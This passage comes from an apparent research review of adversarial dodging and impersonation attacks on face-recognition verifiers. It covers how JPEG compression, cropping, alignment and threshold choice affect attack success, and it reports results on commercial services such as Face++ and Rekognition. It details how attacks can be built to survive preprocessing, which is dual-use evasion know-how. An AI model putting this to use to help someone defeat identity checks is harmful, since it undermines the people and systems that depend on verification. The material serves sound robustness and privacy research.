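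All four filters left the verifier partly vulnerable. JPEG at quality 50 gave the best balance between resisting attacks and recognising clean faces, though median filtering preserved slightly more accuracy on clean faces. This fits the ImageNet results, where fairly strong compression also worked best against this kind of attack.

The strongest attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.010, or about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes this small favour the filters. Mahmoudifar warns that tests with non-adaptive attacks can overestimate robustness.

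The thesis selects its threshold on validation pairs and tests on different people. This is sounder than choosing the threshold on the test pairs, as RobFR did, but it doesn't guarantee a low FAR. The ranking of filters may also change with the threshold, because each filter shifts the scores of same-person and different-person pairs by different amounts.

### JPEG against two dodging attacks

In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) show more clearly what survives compression. They study people who alter their own photographs to avoid recognition, so their main attacks are dodging attacks. They built each attack against three face-recognition networks and tested it on a fourth, with thresholds set for a FAR of 1%.

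One attack was MI-FGSM, the iterative transfer attack from the previous section, which could change every pixel by up to 16 levels. The other, which the researchers designed themselves, predicts how much to change each pixel and concentrates most of the change on the face. They compressed 300 altered photographs at several JPEG qualities and counted how many still avoided a match.

| Attack | Quality 100 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
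|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.9% | 35.5% | 28.7% |
| Face-focused attack | 93.2% | 92.9% | 92.0% |

JPEG compression at quality 30 stopped about half of the successful MI-FGSM images but almost none of those from the face-focused attack. About 72% of the energy in MI-FGSM's perturbation is in fine detail, while about 70% of the energy in the face-focused attack's perturbation is in gradual variations, which JPEG preserves well. The JPEG-resistant face attack by Guo, Zhou and colleagues deliberately exploits the same weakness by smoothing the perturbation while building it.

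The spectrum may not fully explain the result, because the face-focused attack was also much stronger before compression. A different disturbance, which every real face-recognition system applies, makes it easier to separate the effects of strength and smoothness.

### Cropping and resizing as accidental defenses

Face-recognition systems crop, align and resize images before passing them to the network. These steps are meant to improve recognition, but they also resample any adversarial perturbation, so an attack designed for a different crop can lose much of its effect.

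Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the target network but varied the face detector. They tested seven detectors and three dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. When the attacker and the target used the same detector, an attack called LowKey always succeeded. When one used MediaPipe and the other OpenCV, its success rate was 22% in one arrangement and 95% with the detectors swapped.

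The part of the photograph that the system kept mattered most, while the interpolation method used to shrink the face made little difference. When the attacker optimised over randomly chosen detectors and resizing methods, success on unfamiliar systems rose by up to 27%.

In an example in Croft and colleagues' paper, two faces match when their cosine similarity is above 0.15. The LFW thresholds for the two ArcFace networks in RobFR correspond to about 0.28. If Croft and colleagues used 0.15 throughout, their verifier was looser than those two networks, which would make dodging harder and the attacks look weaker.

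Parlayıcı and colleagues examined a larger mismatch. Many published tests shrink the whole photograph to the network's input size, whereas real systems align and crop the face first. The researchers scored the same 1,000 altered photographs per test network both ways, with a separate 1% threshold for each. MI-FGSM's dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, a relative drop of 56%. The face-focused attack fell from 92.9% to 86.0%, a relative drop of 7%.

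Resampling accounted for about 27 of the roughly 31 points that MI-FGSM lost in a follow-up test, while cropping away part of the perturbation accounted for less than 5. Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 112 pixels samples the image at regularly spaced positions, and MI-FGSM fits its perturbation closely to those positions. Moving them by half an output pixel, which is just over one pixel of the original photograph, reduced the attack's success rate on one network from 66.0% to 10.5%.

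A half-pixel shift therefore weakened this attack more than JPEG at quality 30 did, although the JPEG figures are averages over four networks. The shift barely affected the face-focused attack, which lost at most 3.5 points on any network.

Resampling isn't inherently protective, however. TIP-IM, a dodging attack built on aligned faces, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the system shrank the whole photograph and 42.9% of the time when it aligned the face. Attacks work better on the kind of input they were built for, and in this case the realistic system used aligned faces.

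### A measured version of the margin account

If margin protects an attack, a stronger attack should be more likely to survive the same disturbance. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested MI-FGSM at six strengths, again comparing the shrunken whole photograph with the aligned face. The last column shows how much alignment increased the cosine similarity between the altered face and its owner's original photograph.

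| Largest change per pixel | Dodging success, whole photograph | Share of that success lost after alignment | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 3.2% | 82% | 0.030 |
| 12 levels | 25.2% | 44% | 0.037 |
| 16 levels | 59.6% | 37% | 0.037 |
| 21 levels | 84.5% | 24% | 0.034 |
| 26 levels | 93.2% | 12% | 0.032 |
| 32 levels | 96.3% | 5% | 0.028 |

Alignment moved the faces back by about the same distance at every attack strength. As the margin account predicts, the weakest attacks lost most of their successes because few had gone far past the threshold, and the strongest lost very few.

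Aligned faces of strangers are less alike than whole photographs of strangers, so the similarity required for a match also fell, by about 0.04 on average. A dodging attack had to get below this lower threshold, which reduced its margin by about as much as the rise in similarity did.

The result also differs from the simple model in the previous section, which assumed that a filter undoes a fixed share of the attack's progress. Here, a stronger attack didn't lose more similarity than a weaker one, so extra strength helped the attacker more than it would under that model. However, the experiment tested dodging and resampling, and an impersonation attack under JPEG or blurring might behave differently. Changes of 32 levels are also easy to see in many photographs.

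(The loss at 16 levels is 37% here instead of 56% because the researchers prepared the inputs to one of the attacker's networks differently in the main test. With the correct preparation, the main test also gave about 36%.)

A second experiment varied where the perturbation went and how smooth it was, while keeping its average allowance at 16 levels.

| Perturbation | Success, whole photograph | Success, aligned face | Change after a half-pixel shift |
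|---|---|---|---|
| Even, fine-grained | 60.1% | 38.4% | −31.2 points |
| Concentrated on the face, fine-grained | 92.9% | 86.0% | −16.6 points |
| Even, smooth | 41.3% | 31.5% | −0.4 points |
| Concentrated on the face, smooth | 91.8% | 87.6% | −0.2 points |

The half-pixel shift had almost no effect on smooth attacks, even when they were weaker to begin with. Concentrating the perturbation on the face reduced the loss caused by alignment from 21.7 points to 6.9. Part of this advantage comes from greater strength on the face, because the face-focused versions could change some pixels by up to 32 levels. An attack can therefore survive preprocessing either by being stronger than it needs to be or by avoiding the detail that preprocessing disturbs, and the most durable attacks do both.

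### Attacks built with alignment in mind

Attackers can avoid most of the loss in success that alignment causes. Parlayıcı and colleagues included cropping and alignment in the attack's search and added small random errors to the estimated positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. They used the aligned face in about half of the steps and the whole photograph in the rest. On aligned faces, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 24.4% to 74.6%, and the face-focused attack's rose from 86.0% to 98.2%.

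The gain was also large on three newer networks that the attacks had never used. Ordinary MI-FGSM succeeded 40.9% of the time on whole photographs but only 1.9% on aligned faces, so a test on realistic input would have made these networks look almost immune. The version that allowed for alignment reached 47.3%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested Face++, a commercial service, and got results similar to those from the realistic laboratory system. MI-FGSM succeeded on 13.1% of 99 photographs, compared with laboratory rates of 13.0% on aligned faces and 72.0% on whole photographs. Adjusting the attack to allow for alignment raised its success rate on Face++ to 56.6%. The service's pipeline is secret, but the attacker needed only to assume that it aligned faces in the usual way.

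### Why a new filter needs a new threshold

A verifier's threshold has a known FAR only for images prepared in the same way as those used to set it. With a new filter, the old threshold will accept more strangers if the filter makes them look more alike, and will be stricter than intended if it makes them look less alike.

Parlayıcı and colleagues found this mistake throughout the research on altering faces for privacy. Of the 13 published methods they examined, ten use the same four thresholds, one for each of four networks, meant to give a FAR of 1%. The thresholds date from 2021 or earlier, and none of the papers explains how they were derived. On aligned faces, they give a FAR of 0.8% to 2.0%. On whole photographs, which several of these methods use, the FAR is 2.3% to 5.4%.

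The worst case was a small network called MobileFace. The average similarity between strangers was 0.018 for aligned faces and 0.090 for whole photographs, presumably because whole photographs share features such as background and framing. The scores also spread out more, with a standard deviation of 0.111 instead of 0.100. For this network, the 1% threshold lies 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so it has to rise by

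$$(0.090 - 0.018) + 2.7 \times (0.111 - 0.100) \approx 0.10$$

This takes it from 0.288 to 0.390. An operator who kept the old value would have a much looser verifier than intended.

An unadjusted threshold can also make preprocessing, such as face alignment, look like a defense. AMT-GAN is an impersonation attack that adds makeup to a face. With unadjusted thresholds, its success rate fell from 30.2% on whole photographs to 17.4% on aligned faces. With the correct threshold for each kind of input, the rates were 14.1% and 12.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

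Most of the apparent protection came from comparing a loose verifier with a stricter one. The SemanticAdv defense test may have the same problem, since its description doesn't mention resetting the thresholds after filtering. In the AMT-GAN test, a half-pixel shift reduced the attack's success by only about 2 points, which gives some independent support to the idea that impersonations made by editing a face survive mild disturbances.

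Some changes to the pipeline require only a small adjustment to the threshold. When the researchers took a threshold that gave a 1% FAR on one aligned crop and applied it to another with a different resolution or slightly wider framing, the FAR stayed between 0.97% and 1.11%. When they applied it to a simple box around the face, without alignment, the FAR rose to between 2.6% and 8.9%. JPEG and blurring don't change the framing, so they may shift the scores less than the unaligned box did, but a small shift matters more when the target FAR is low.

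### What resetting the threshold costs genuine users

Suppose similarity scores follow bell curves. Before filtering, pairs of strangers average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and same-person pairs average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Blurring removes some of the detail that distinguishes faces, which raises the strangers' average to 0.05 and lowers the same-person average to 0.57. The standard deviations stay the same.

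| Intended FAR | False-reject rate (FRR) before the blur | FAR after the blur, old threshold | FRR after the blur, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.48% | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 2.9% | 0.064% | 10.9% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a test at a loose threshold can make a filter look almost harmless. The blur makes the verifier reject seven more rightful owners in every thousand at a FAR of 1%, and 80 more at a FAR of 0.01%. The operator could keep the old threshold instead, but the FAR would then be more than six times the intended rate.

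If strangers' similarity scores followed a bell curve, the 1% threshold would be 2.33 standard deviations above the average. On the four older networks that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured, it was between about 2.4 and 2.7. More strangers therefore have unusually high similarity than the curve predicts, and a strict threshold may have to be higher than a bell curve suggests.

The same researchers tested whether JPEG compression alone could stop an unaltered photograph from matching its own original, and found that it never did. This suggests that compression doesn't severely damage the image, but the test doesn't measure FRR, which requires comparing different photographs of the same person.

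An operator also has to decide whether to blur the enrolled photographs. If the system blurs only the new image, it compares a blurred face with a sharp one, which may further lower the similarity of same-person pairs. Blurring both avoids this mismatch, but the system then has to recompute every stored embedding. If the operator has deleted the photographs and kept only the embeddings, users would need to enrol again.

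Kilany and Mahfouz describe defenses that purify only the adversarial images, to avoid the high FRR caused by altering genuine ones. These defenses depend on a detector, and any attack it missed would reach the verifier unfiltered.

### Few attack studies use a strict threshold

The research that Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed usually tests at a FAR of 1%. The oldest code they traced, from a 2021 attack called Adv-Makeup, lists thresholds for 10%, 1% and 0.1%, but later papers used only the 1% threshold. Qiu and colleagues are unusual in testing at 0.01%, as are Wei and colleagues in their study of de-identification.

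Part of the difficulty is finding enough faces. Parlayıcı and colleagues set most of their thresholds with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. A FAR of 0.01% would allow about 12 false matches among those pairs, and a few people with common-looking faces could account for most of them. The researchers treat their sample size as 500 photographs rather than 124,750 pairs.

A verifier's advertised FAR can be wrong, so it needs to be measured. On Face++, the threshold documented as giving a FAR of 0.1% accepted 1.7% of 300 pairs of strangers. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.8%, but even 0.5% is five times the documented rate. Qiu and colleagues had found a similar rate, so their results for Face++ at a "0.1%" FAR were probably obtained at a considerably higher one.

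When FAR is measured loosely, thresholds with the same measured FAR can differ widely in how often attacks succeed. Amazon's Rekognition service scores pairs of faces from 0 to 100, and none of the 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10, so every threshold from 10 to 90 had a measured FAR of zero. As the threshold rose from 10 to 90, the dodging success of MI-FGSM with alignment rose from 9% to 65%.
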